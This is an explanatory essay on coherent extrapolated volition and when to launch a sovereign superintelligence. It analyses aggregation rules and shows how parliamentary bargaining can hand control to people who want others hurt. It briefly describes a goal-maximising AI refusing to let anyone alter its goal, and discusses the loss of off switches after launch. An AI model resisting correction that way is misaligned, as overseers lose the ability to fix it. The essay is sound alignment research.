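# When, if ever, to launch an AI built to carry out humanity's combined values

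## What such a project would launch, and why the decision is hard to take back

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, look for where those wishes agree, and act on the agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. CEV remains one of the better-known answers to the question of what goal such a machine should have.

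A project's alignment target is the goal it is trying to give its AI. Launching means taking the step after which a powerful autonomous AI acts on its goal and people can no longer count on correcting it. A launch standard is a rule about what must be true before anyone takes that step. Choosing a target does not settle whether to launch. Someone can think CEV is the best target available and still think that nobody should launch an AI with that target, this decade or ever.

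### From one person's wishes to everyone's

An AI of this kind would have to do two things: extrapolate each person's wishes, and combine the results.

Extrapolation means working out what a person would want with more knowledge, better reasoning and more self-understanding. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice. You find only lemonade in the refrigerator, and you bring it because you think your friend would ask for it if they could see what you see. Extrapolation is harder when it involves more than supplying missing facts. A person bent on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. Someone who wants green shoes outlawed, and believes they want this out of pure goodwill, might drop the idea on seeing how much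 bitterness towards people who wear green shoes lay behind it.

The lemonade example makes this look more innocent than it is, because your friend would agree at once if you explained. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person who supposedly has it. At long distance, the present-day person can't understand the wish, and so can't check it. He thought people should act on a friend's extrapolated wish only if the friend would readily agree, since we are bad at guessing further and too fond of meddling. CEV would let an AI go further, on the assumption that it could extrapolate far better than we can.

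Combining the results requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's wishes into one goal or decision. Suppose two people want juice and you can carry only one kind. You bring a kind they both like. If there is none, on Arbital's account you find a kind that one likes and the other can put up with, and perhaps flip a coin over who wins. The coin gives them equal chances regardless of who cares more, while another rule might weigh how much each cares. Their wishes don't determine which rule to use, so two AI projects could extrapolate everyone identically and still produce very different futures.

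In the 2004 document, CEV is what humanity would want with more knowledge and quicker minds, if we were also "more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer maturing in one another's company. The AI should act where these wishes converge and leave matters open where they diverge. Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes diverge on everything, the whole attempt should fail visibly and do no harm.

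The protections in the original sketch are not fixed parts of the proposal. By the time Yudkowsky finished the document, he had come to see CEV as a starting procedure that would find out what arrangement people want and might then replace itself with something else. Rules requiring compromise might interfere with that, so he allowed them in the starting procedure only if they did not.

The later definition on Arbital is tidier. The AI does what people now alive would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It acts on these wishes only to the extent that most people would predictably share them. For example, nearly everyone might object to being made into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave that choice alone.

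In this version, every living person counts equally, including small children and members of uncontacted tribes. Animals and the dead get no share of their own; the reasoning is that the living would protect them if, on reflection, they thought it right. A commenter on the page doubted that this was the obvious place to draw the line. One could just as well weight people by their present influence, or count everyone who has ever lived, and there are arguments for each. The objection seems right, at least as a warning that "what humanity wants" is undefined until someone picks a rule for counting people.

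### Missing the target, and hitting a bad one

*How to specify an alignment target* (Richard Juggins, 2025) describes the usual way of dividing the alignment problem into two tasks. Engineers have to find out how to give an AI any chosen goal, somebody has to decide which goal to choose, and a project can fail at either task.

The project may miss its target. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers train an AI to make humans smile, and it ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces because the goal it acquired was not the one its makers had in mind. Or the project may hit its target, but the target may be bad. His example is *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's science-fiction story about robots that protect people from all pain and danger and leave them no liberty. The robots do what their maker built them to do. Yudkowsky thought this kind of failure was rarer, but only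 because a project has to succeed at everything else before it can fail this way.

The argument over launching is mostly about bad targets. A launch standard that reads "wait until alignment is solved" deals with the smiley faces and says nothing about the robots, unless "solved" quietly includes having chosen well. Cederborg and Chi, in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, propose studying the gap directly: take a proposed target, assume that the project hits it, and ask what happens next. (The ideas are largely Thomas Cederborg's. Chi helped to write them up and disagrees with some of the details.)

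Their main example is parliamentary CEV, a version in which delegates, one for each person, bargain over what the AI will do. Its bargaining rules favour people who want to hurt others. This flaw went unnoticed for many years, even though the proposal was fairly prominent. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a 2023 note on Arbital. The case shows that a target can look reasonable to many clever readers and still be catastrophic, though one case isn't enough to estimate how common such flaws are.

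Juggins points out that the two failures are not cleanly separate. He describes a target as passing through three forms: a rough idea, a detailed specification, and an encoding that a training process can use. When the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant to be "helpful and harmless", it wrote no specification and went more or less straight from the phrase to crowd workers' ratings of the model's answers. If an assistant trained like that behaves badly, there may be no fact about whether it missed the target or the target was bad, because there was no specification to compare it with.

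CEV is also a complicated, recursive goal, and even phrases such as "know more" carry value judgements that an AI would have to get right. This makes a project that aims at CEV more likely to produce an AI that pursues something else. A simpler goal, such as a short list of principles, would be easier to implement correctly, but Yudkowsky objected to short lists because people care about hundreds of things, and an AI that faithfully served ten of them would trample the rest.

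### Why there may be no second attempt

A sovereign AI is a powerful AI that acts on its own goal without waiting for human orders. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* describes such an AI as "intended to neither require nor accept further direction". A limited AI carries out bounded tasks, such as stopping rival AI projects, under human instruction. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, one advantage of a limited AI is that it can ask its users questions before and during the job, provided that it recognises when an order is ambiguous. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* goes further, arguing that if an AI is built only to follow a person's instructions, its makers don't have to specify human values precisely and can use its help to keep it aligned as it grows more capable.

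The loss of control over a sovereign AI is partly deliberate. Programmers who could keep steering a CEV would in effect rule the world, and Yudkowsky wanted to deny them that power. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," but the programmers lose even the off switch when they set the AI irrevocably in motion.

People who launch such an AI may later change their minds and want to take it back. Yudkowsky observed that a self-modifying AI that maximises a fixed goal won't let anyone tamper with that goal, because a future in which it pursues a different goal is worse when judged by its current one. People also might not know what to correct. Juggins expects that once an AI is broadly superhuman and is remaking the world in ways people can't follow, they will find it much harder to refine its target than they did before.

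CEV has its own correction mechanism. If humanity's extrapolated wishes were against the arrangement, the AI should rewrite itself or shut down, and if people would predictably regret something later, it should change course now. Juggins calls a target like this semi-static, because people set up the procedure for updating the goal once and the AI runs it from then on. But the correction depends on the same extrapolation and aggregation rule as the rest of CEV. If the rule gives power to the wrong people, they also decide whether anything needs correcting. Yudkowsky considered adding an outside check, a "last judge" who would look at the predicted result and could veto the launch.

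A project doesn't have to begin with a sovereign. Arbital advises against making CEV the goal of anyone's first advanced AI, since getting it right on the first try seems unlikely. It recommends first building a limited AI to get the world out of immediate danger. The people involved might agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards.

All of this assumes a single moment of launch, but there may not be one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concedes that superintelligence may arrive gradually, through many small advances and deployments and through integration into the economy. He still models a single launch because it makes the structure of the choice easier to see, and he expects the main considerations to apply to a gradual arrival too.

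For the question of irreversibility, I think what carries over is the loss of correction, which can happen without anybody deciding on it.

Juggins describes a lab that updates its target with each new model until one model becomes too capable for the lab's process to handle, and whatever target is in place at that point stays for good. Cederborg and Chi argue that an AI assistant that helps "us" get what "we" want must already contain some way of settling disagreements among us, so part of the target is in place before anyone has debated it. If targets get fixed in these ways, a launch standard has to apply to steps that look routine at the time.

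### What could come of it

The debate compares four kinds of outcome. In a good one, the AI removes the worst dangers and leaves people free to run their own lives. Yudkowsky imagined a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, with the AI keeping out of the details. In a mediocre but permanent outcome, as in *With Folded Hands*, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose something they care about. The third is extinction, as in the smiley-face example. The fourth is worse than extinction, a future with so much suffering that it would be better if no one existed. Writers also call this an s-risk when the scale is very large.

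How a project fails affects which of these outcomes it gets. Yudkowsky expected careless builders to kill everyone, which is plausible because an AI with a more or less accidental goal has no particular use for people. An AI whose goal is about people will probably keep them around, so it could also confine or torment them for a very long time. An AI whose goal narrowly misses the intended one might do the same. As engineers get better at giving AIs the goals they intend, the remaining danger may therefore shift from extinction towards mediocre or terrible futures. Each technical advance will look like progress towards a safe launch to anyone who compares only a good future with extinction, but perhaps not to anyone who takes the fourth outcome seriously.

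No one has yet shown a reliable way to install a goal like CEV. Bostrom still treats catastrophic failure at launch as a risk to reduce through further safety work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. People are debating the launch anyway because there may be little time to do so later. Cederborg and Chi worry that whoever first controls a strong limited AI will come under political pressure to launch a sovereign with whatever target looks best at the time.

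Some people would launch once the technical problem of alignment is solved. Others would never launch an AI that takes its goal from a group, however the group's wishes are combined. A third camp would postpone the launch. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a version in which governments declare a moratorium, enforce it with an AI that follows their instructions, and use that AI to work out how to align a sovereign before launching one. Bostrom would weigh the risk of launching against the harm of waiting, as a patient with a fatal disease weighs a dangerous operation.

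## The case for launching once the alignment problem is solved

Suppose engineers could reliably give an AI any goal they chose. Launching a sovereign AI would still be justified only if they had a goal that would turn out well even when the people choosing it were wrong about ethics. CEV's supporters think it is such a goal, or the closest anyone has proposed. Their case looks strongest when CEV is compared with the usual alternatives, a list of principles or the values of whoever builds the machine first.

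Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gives the general argument. He assumes that people have solved the technical problem and asks which final goal they should install. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Earlier generations were confidently wrong too. Parisians in the sixteenth century enjoyed watching cats burn, and the American South practised slavery with the full support of law and custom. Bostrom thinks we are very likely making grave moral mistakes as well, and a permanent goal based on our present convictions would lock them in.

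Picking the right theory wouldn't be enough either. Take hedonism, on which only pleasure is good and only pain is bad. A builder would still have to decide how to weigh a pleasure's intensity against its duration, whether pleasures cancel pains, whether two exact copies of a brain state count double, and what to do about tiny chances of enormous pleasure. Bostrom thinks a wrong answer to any one of these could be catastrophic. If there were ten such questions, and the builder had an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 11%. (The figures are only an illustration.)

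Bostrom's alternative is "indirect normativity", in which the builders give the AI an abstract condition that the right standard must meet, and the AI works out which standard meets it. He argues that we should defer to a superintelligence where we can, because its beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true on most topics. CEV is his main example, but the argument applies equally to other indirect goals, such as one that refers only to a single billionaire's considered wishes. The reasons for consulting everyone come mostly from the 2004 document.

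### What the 2004 reasons buy

Yudkowsky gave seven reasons for CEV. The most basic was to defend the people now alive, the future of the species, and "humane" nature, by which he meant what people, being human, wish they were. A goal drawn from the whole of human psychology includes the wishes for survival, liberty, fun and fairness without anyone having to remember to list them.

He also wanted to leave room for moral growth. In 2004 many people could still remember when black passengers had to ride at the back of the bus, and he thought some ordinary practice of our own, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school, might one day look as bad. An AI that extrapolates people's wishes could find the objection early, but only if it can distinguish moral growth from other changes in people's views. Arbital proposes counting changes that come from learning facts, hearing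 more arguments or understanding oneself better. Predicting what people will believe in a thousand years wouldn't work, because by then they might have accidentally put themselves into a state of bliss while modifying their own brains.

Yudkowsky's third reason was that humanity shouldn't spend eternity wishing the programmers had done something else. People kept offering him their four great moral principles without a plan for what to do if the principles were wrong. He designed CEV to be able to rewrite itself or shut down in case of such mistakes.

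The programmers also shouldn't take control of the future, so they get no bigger vote than anyone else. For this reason, Yudkowsky refused even to write in a bill of rights. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce one, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He admitted that this restraint was risky. If only 20% of people turned out to care about niceness after extrapolation, the other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create innocent minds and torture them. He called this a real possibility and proposed letting the programmers, or a last judge, refuse to launch. The programmers would still have some influence, because everything that follows starts from their definition of extrapolation.

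His next reason was to give people no motive to fight over the starting design. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were careful enough to fear their own mistakes, and who asked themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he wouldn't do it. They would need advice that he could accept and that would rescue even a builder with terrible values, such as "extrapolate beyond your present self, and include everyone". They should then follow that advice themselves. Yudkowsky tried to follow the advice he thought such terrorists would give him.

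The sixth reason was to keep humanity in charge of its own destiny. He thought direct voting was a bad way to run the world because people vote for things they would regret if they understood more. As people grow wiser, their votes should come to match their extrapolated wishes, and votes could then settle matters directly. CEV would act as a guardian only until then. The last reason, to help people, got only a couple of sentences.

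### When the AI should hold back

An AI acting on wishes that nobody has yet expressed needs a way to tell when not to act on them. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how problematic a wish is: spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard the wish would be to explain to you. Under his proposal, the AI gives a wish less weight as any of these increases, and the weight falls much faster for wishes that it do something than for wishes that it not do something.

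Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that extrapolates humanity very far and finds an 80% probability that our remote successors attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could follow. The prediction has some spread, or uncertainty, and the distance between us and those successors is about as great as it could be. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI would not start filling people's lives with cheesecake, as it would if it simply multiplied the probability by the value, because a positive project that people can't understand needs much more certainty and agreement. It would probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist, since this keeps the option open if the extrapolation is right and does little harm if it is wrong. If the successors also wanted to be rid of their craving, their wishes would conflict, which Yudkowsky calls muddle, and the case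 for acting would be weaker still.

The AI wouldn't need to predict what each person would want. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would support some measure, and Yudkowsky thought this might be enough for what he called emergency first aid. If there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way. Bostrom similarly reads the proposal as letting the AI act on its certainty that we wouldn't want to live in constant agony, even though it may be unable to predict the details of what we would wish.

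Yudkowsky called the three measures ad hoc and gave no thresholds or formula for combining them. High thresholds could let a minority who think death is good for people stop the AI from curing ageing, while a large majority could approve of harming a small group if the thresholds were low. His preference for prevention over action is also less cautious than it sounds, because an AI can do great harm by forbidding things. He did ask for more agreement when a prohibition rules out a wider range of futures, which would help guard against sweeping bans.

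### How confident a project would have to be

By Arbital's standard, developers should have a very advanced AI carry out CEV only if they are "extremely confident" that they can align it on complicated targets. Arbital therefore advises building a limited AI first. Part of the difficulty of starting with CEV is that developers might need to build a system that learns goals, use it to teach an AI to do what they mean, and then tell that AI to carry out CEV. If AI of human-level generality is twenty years away or less, Arbital recommends planning for a limited AI. CEV would be a good first target only if it turned out to be formally simpler than it looks and there were an unusually long time to work on safety.

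"Extremely confident" does not specify a probability. Yudkowsky's 2004 document proposes something closer to a test, that programmers should not set an AI irrevocably in motion until they have verified that it is significantly better than they are at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. This rule is demanding, but hard to apply where it matters most. Programmers can plant known faults in a design and see whether the AI finds them, but they can't grade its performance on faults that no human has thought of.

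A project also cannot keep trying until something works. Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to rethink their whole strategy if their first definition failed, and he would have allowed them about three attempts in all. This limit makes sense because, as Arbital explains, the version that passed after a dozen attempts would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

Yudkowsky has since made the standard stricter. In his 2023 note on the flaw in parliamentary CEV, he wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot it, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even with a long time to deliberate. By that standard, even a complete solution to the technical problem wouldn't be enough for people like us to launch, because the builders would also need to judge well what the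 AI should aim for.

### Why everyone, and not just the builders

A company that had solved alignment could build the AI to follow the company's own values or the extrapolated wishes of its staff. Arbital argues that this would be acting like a jerk towards everybody else, and that doing what everyone would agree on is about the least jerkish thing a builder can do.

The argument about conflict is that people with different values, such as Alice and Bob, may agree on a procedure before they know its result. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI with the other's figure built into it, and a figure halfway between would please nobody. They can still agree to build an AI that weighs the evidence properly, since each expects the evidence to lead to the right figure. If Alice instead wants the AI to follow only her own extrapolated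 wishes, she can hardly persuade Carol, who has no reason to prefer Alice's wishes to Bob's, so including everyone is the obvious arrangement to agree on.

The argument for extrapolating only the builders' wishes depends on the builders being decent, which outsiders can't check and the builders themselves judge poorly. If they are decent, their extrapolated wishes will include concern for the rest of humanity, and if they would on reflection want to include everyone, the AI will discover that and do it. A small group of like-minded people should also agree about more than humanity as a whole. But a company that announced such a plan would give every rival a reason to launch first and every government a reason to stop it.

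Equal shares might not keep the peace, though. A commenter on the Arbital page pointed out that equal shares would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. If the aim is to leave nobody with a reason to defect, the natural scheme gives powerful people more influence. The future may be so rich that people who mainly want happy lives of their own need not mind losing influence, but this reply works much less well for people who care how the whole world goes, because their wishes compete for the same resources. Fairness and peace are separate reasons for including everyone, and they may call for different weights.

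Another alternative is to give each person an AI that serves that person's own wishes. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point because any mistake in the rules about how individuals affect one another would be permanent. Separate individual procedures have no way to rewrite those rules, whereas a collective procedure can decide to hand power to individuals. He also worried that an AI that followed only an infant's own extrapolated wishes might turn it into something very strange, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult.

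### Too many versions, or no agreement at all

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010), Nick Tarleton supports the general approach but treats CEV as a family of algorithms that all correct people's factual mistakes, let them reflect, and combine the results. These three steps can be done in six orders, which aren't guaranteed to give the same result. For example, two neighbours might both want a bridge torn down, one because she wrongly thinks it is unsafe and the other because he hates the noise. Correcting her mistake first makes them disagree, whereas combining their wishes first produces a joint wish to demolish the bridge, with no shared belief behind it to correct.

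Yudkowsky wasn't much troubled by the possibility that different versions would lead to different futures. If those futures are all good, any of the versions will do, and an adequate version can work out a better one and replace itself with it. This reply holds as long as every version that a sensible team might pick is at least adequate, but parliamentary CEV looked sensible and was inadequate.

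Combining people's wishes also poses a mathematical difficulty. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous post, applies Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to CEV. Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always satisfy four modest fairness conditions and still give a consistent order. The post argues, citing a 1977 theorem by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler, that the problem remains even if we also measure how strongly people prefer things. Yudkowsky asked in the comments what would go wrong if the AI just added up everyone's utilities, the numbers that represent how much each person values each outcome. Other commenters replied that the 1977 theorem doesn't cover this, because it treats one person's units as having no fixed size relative to another's. Adding utilities requires fixing those sizes, and a person with enormous units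 would outweigh everybody else. Yudkowsky suggested an auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out CEV, but the builders would have to choose a scale for comparing people's utilities, and they couldn't derive it from people's rankings alone.

Yudkowsky thought there were reasons to expect extrapolated humanity to agree on some things. Many disagreements rest on factual errors or poor reasoning. Hatreds also tend to cancel, because two groups that want each other to suffer have equal and opposite wishes, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This argument is only suggestive. Hatreds wouldn't cancel if most people hated the same small group, and how far real people would converge is partly an empirical question.

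Arbital replies that you can help people even if their preferences are inconsistent. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits those choices, but you could still let them choose among all three at once, or leave the toppings to them and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. On this view, a definition of extrapolation is probably silly if it yields no agreement even about being eaten by a paperclip-making machine. But builders who reject every definition that yields no agreement risk eventually choosing one that creates agreement where none exists. Yudkowsky therefore allowed them to vary only how far to extrapolate and which of two orders of evaluation to use. If that failed, he said, they should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense, and stop.

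### Why its proponents aren't asking for a launch

In *Aligned to whom?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to the development of superintelligence. They consider the choice of values moot for now, because nobody can get any particular goal into an AI. In their view, anyone who built a superintelligence today would get everyone killed, whatever values they had meant to give it.

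Yudkowsky and Soares also think that arguing about the choice is harmful, because it makes superintelligence look like a prize for whoever gets there first, and countries that see it that way will race to build it. People who disagree about religion and politics can still agree that they don't want to be killed, so Yudkowsky and Soares want world leaders to settle whether to rush ahead before they discuss what a safe superintelligence should do. Their case for an international ban doesn't depend on how that later discussion turns out.

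CEV is still their answer to it. They would extrapolate the values of all living humans, because that is the obvious default that people who disagree could settle on, though they don't claim it is ideal. The AI would have to solve only enough of the problems in human life to make a catastrophic result unlikely.

It seems sensible to leave the choice of values out of treaty negotiations, but it would be riskier for everyone to put off working on it until engineers can load a goal into an AI. The flaw in parliamentary CEV went unnoticed for years even without a deadline, and a project that had just solved alignment might have little time to look for such flaws if rivals were close behind.

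## How reasonable rules for combining wishes can give control to the cruel or the single-minded

Thomas Cederborg found the flaw in parliamentary CEV by assuming that the engineers had done everything right. Even an AI that knew exactly what each of eight billion people would want on reflection, and represented them all perfectly, would need a rule for combining their wishes. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg examines several such rules and asks what kind of person would have too much influence under each.

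The rules come from voting theory, economics and moral philosophy, where they work tolerably well. Cederborg objects that people carry over their intuitions about a rule from the setting where they learned it, and that these intuitions fail when a very powerful AI carries out the decision.

### A majority that barely cares

The Condorcet criterion is a popular test of voting rules. It requires a rule to choose the option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote, if there is one. Scott Garrabrant has proposed a version in which people compare lotteries over outcomes instead of single outcomes.

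Suppose 51% of extrapolated humanity agree about everything and would mildly prefer, other things being equal, that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option beats any alternative by 51 to 49, so every Condorcet rule selects it. Garrabrant's version gives the same answer, because the majority prefers a "lottery" that always delivers its favourite outcome. The 49% may dread this outcome more than any other, but the result of a one-on-one vote depends only on how many people prefer each option, not on how strongly they prefer it.

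In ordinary politics, this defect is minor because a majority that hardly cares won't fight courts, constitutions and perhaps a civil war to persecute half a country. A sovereign AI could carry out the persecution without requiring any effort or risk from the majority.

A majority that agrees about everything seems unlikely, though Cederborg suggests that extrapolation might make one more likely if many people value having the same values as the majority. The criterion requires less agreement than he assumes, since an outcome that 51% of people rank first will win every one-on-one vote. But with so many possible futures, a majority sharing an exact first choice also seems unlikely. The example is more useful as a proof that the rule doesn't protect minorities than as a forecast.

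An obvious remedy is to give the minority some chance of getting its way, so that the majority would have to offer it something.

### From one person's moral doubts to all of humanity

Nick Bostrom had already proposed this remedy for a different problem. In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), a short blog post, he asked how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. He imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

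If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, a theory with more than half the delegates could ignore the rest. Bostrom therefore had them act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this. A person who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism would live mostly for themselves, but might donate part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up nearly everything else to get that.

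Bostrom presented the parliamentary model as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. Arbital's 2016 page on CEV applied it to a parliament of people. The attraction was that a minority with strong feelings could win on the issue it cared about most. For example, vegans wouldn't need to seize control of a CEV project to protect animals. They could concentrate their influence on that one question, and few other people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence.

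Newberry and Ord gave the fullest account of the rules later, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), which deals only with one person's moral doubts. They call the method "proportional chances voting" and argue that it resists the tyranny of the majority, since even a large bloc has reason to bargain with a small one. They also argue that it resists fanaticism, in which a theory takes over because it assigns enormous importance to everything. A theory's number of delegates depends only on its probability, so higher stakes don't give it more delegates.

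One complication that matters for CEV is that majority votes can form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of delegates rank three options differently: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A parliament that votes on these pairs one at a time can keep replacing each winner with another. Cederborg avoids this by having the delegates vote only once, on which successor AI to build.

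When there is a single vote and the delegates reach no deal, each votes for their own favourite future and expects one randomly drawn ballot to decide everything. I'll call this the random-dictator baseline, and bargaining starts from it. Newberry and Ord dislike the term "random dictator" because the ballot drawn may name a compromise the delegates have already negotiated. That is a fair point about the outcome of bargaining, but the baseline describes what delegates expect if they don't reach a compromise.

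### What a person who wants others hurt can demand

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives two reasons why the outcome of any bargain depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. First, a proposed deal can be considered only if it leaves no party worse off than having no deal. Second, a party that stands to gain little from agreement is in a stronger position.

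Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) applies this to people who want others to suffer. In his example, fanatics believe everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. They would trade a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates believe that any vote for the maximum punishment might decide the outcome, so they will vote for the lesser punishment if that is what it takes to make the fanatics change their votes.

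A parliament of five shows how this works. (The numbers are the present author's, not Cederborg's.) Four people share a preferred future, which each of them values at 1. Each values the maximum punishment at −100, and a future in which the AI does nothing at 0. The fifth person wants the other four to get the maximum punishment. If there is no deal, the four expect an 80% chance of their preferred future and a 20% chance of the punishment:

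0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19.2

Each of the four will therefore accept any certain harm milder than −19.2. Although they outnumber the fanatic four to one, perfectly competent delegates acting in their interests will still vote for them to be harmed.

The worst deal the four would accept is −19.2. Whether they have to accept something that bad depends on the fanatic. If his satisfaction rises in exact proportion to their suffering, a 20% chance of the maximum is worth as much to him as a guaranteed −19.2, and no other deal suits both sides. If a moderate punishment would give him most of what he wants, he'll settle for less, and the bargaining rule determines how much less. He might also accept something other than suffering. The four would rather give him the entire future, and get nothing from it themselves, than go without a deal.

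Yudkowsky's note on Arbital makes this last point with different numbers. Suppose that 1% of people are "trolls" who would sincerely like to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. The other 99% value having no deal at (0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100), or −0.01. That is slightly worse than nothing, so the trolls can demand that all resources be used their way in exchange for doing no harm.

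Smaller groups need a worse threat:

| Fanatics' share of the population | Value of the maximum punishment to everyone else | Value of having no deal to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | −100 | −19.2 |
| 1 in 100 | −100 | −0.01 |
| 1 in a million | −1,000 | about 1 |
| 1 in a million | −10⁹ | about −999 |
| 1 in 8 billion | −10¹² | about −124 |

(Author's calculations, with everyone else's preferred future worth 1.)

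Suppose there are N ordinary people for each fanatic. As a rule of thumb, having no deal becomes worse than nothing once the punishment is more than N times as bad as the preferred future is good. One fanatic in a million can do little with a punishment of −1,000, but with one of −10⁹ he can extract almost anything.

So the result depends on how bad the worst possible harm is, and Cederborg thinks it is extremely bad. In his example of a *lesser* punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments every one of them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. If the AI can devise something far worse, the parliament will treat the heretics as almost indifferent between this punishment and the future they want, because the difference is tiny on a scale that extends to the worst possible harm.

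There may be a limit to how bad people would consider any outcome. Perhaps nobody, even after extrapolation, would consider a trillion tortured minds a thousand times worse than a billion. If so, very small groups of fanatics lose most of their power. But there is no such limit for anyone who thinks suffering adds up across minds, and an AI that can create minds can keep adding to the total. A larger group also doesn't need such extreme outcomes. The five-person example only requires people to consider the worst thing that could happen to them more than four times as bad as the best is good, which doesn't sound unusual.

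Under these rules, a fanatic who sincerely wants to hurt people has a bargaining advantage that a decent person can't copy. Each delegate represents a real person's wishes, and a person with no wish to hurt anyone would gain nothing from a vote for torture. If the talks failed, that person's delegate would vote for their favourite future instead. The fanatic's advantage grows with the harm they want done, so someone who wants a minor injury done to everybody can extract only a minor concession.

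The deal the four make is somewhat perverse. The option with the most votes wins, so if they refused the deal and all voted for their preferred future, it would win by four votes to one. They accept the harm to avoid a risk that doesn't exist, because they have been misled about how the parliament works. Telling them the truth would end the fanatic's hold over them, but any united majority would then also know that it was certain to win, and 51% could do as they liked with the other 49%. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* reaches the same result when Cederborg considers removing chance from the parliament.

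### Why the flaw was easy to miss

Newberry and Ord's argument about fanaticism isn't wrong, but it guards against a different danger from the one Cederborg describes. They were worried about a theory that controls the decision because it places too much weight on the outcome. Cederborg's fanatic may not care much more than anyone else, but he gains power because other people stand to lose so much if he gets his way.

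Moral theories rarely have this sort of leverage over each other. Someone torn between utilitarianism and Kantian ethics won't find that either one requires tormenting the other. A theory could logically require this, and it would then dominate Bostrom's original parliament too, but a person with ordinary moral doubts can safely ignore the possibility. With billions of people in the parliament, though, Cederborg considers it certain that some would want to hurt others, but how many still would after extrapolation is a separate question.

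A reviewer of Cederborg's 2023 post thought it should have included a smaller example, since five people with a supply of cake and spankings would have the same problem if one of them were a sadist. The reviewer also doubted that a real superintelligence would have goals nearly as clean and analysable as parliamentary CEV. That seems likely, and it limits what we can learn from the example about the machines companies will actually build. Someone who intends to launch a sovereign AI with a carefully chosen goal has less reason to be reassured, because a goal too messy to analyse could contain the same flaw and nobody could find it.

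### Changing the starting point

In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky rejected the random dictator as a starting point for the bargaining, but he didn't say where it should start instead.

Among the other starting points that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list for bargaining between moral theories is the "anti-utopia point", at which each party gets the worst result available to it. Starting there doesn't help the four, although it sounds fairer because it is harsher on everyone. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule, picks the deal with the largest product of everybody's gains over the starting point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two parties have exactly two basic options to mix and start from the anti-utopia point, this rule gives each of them the same as a random dictator would. In the five-person example, if the fanatic's satisfaction is proportional to the harm, the four again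 get −19.2 (author's calculation).

The bargaining could start from the AI doing nothing. The four then get 0 if there is no deal, and the fanatic can't threaten them. But if he cares only about their suffering, any future better for them is worse for him. He has no reason to agree to it, so the AI does nothing. If he wants other things as well, he may agree to let them prosper in exchange for some of those things.

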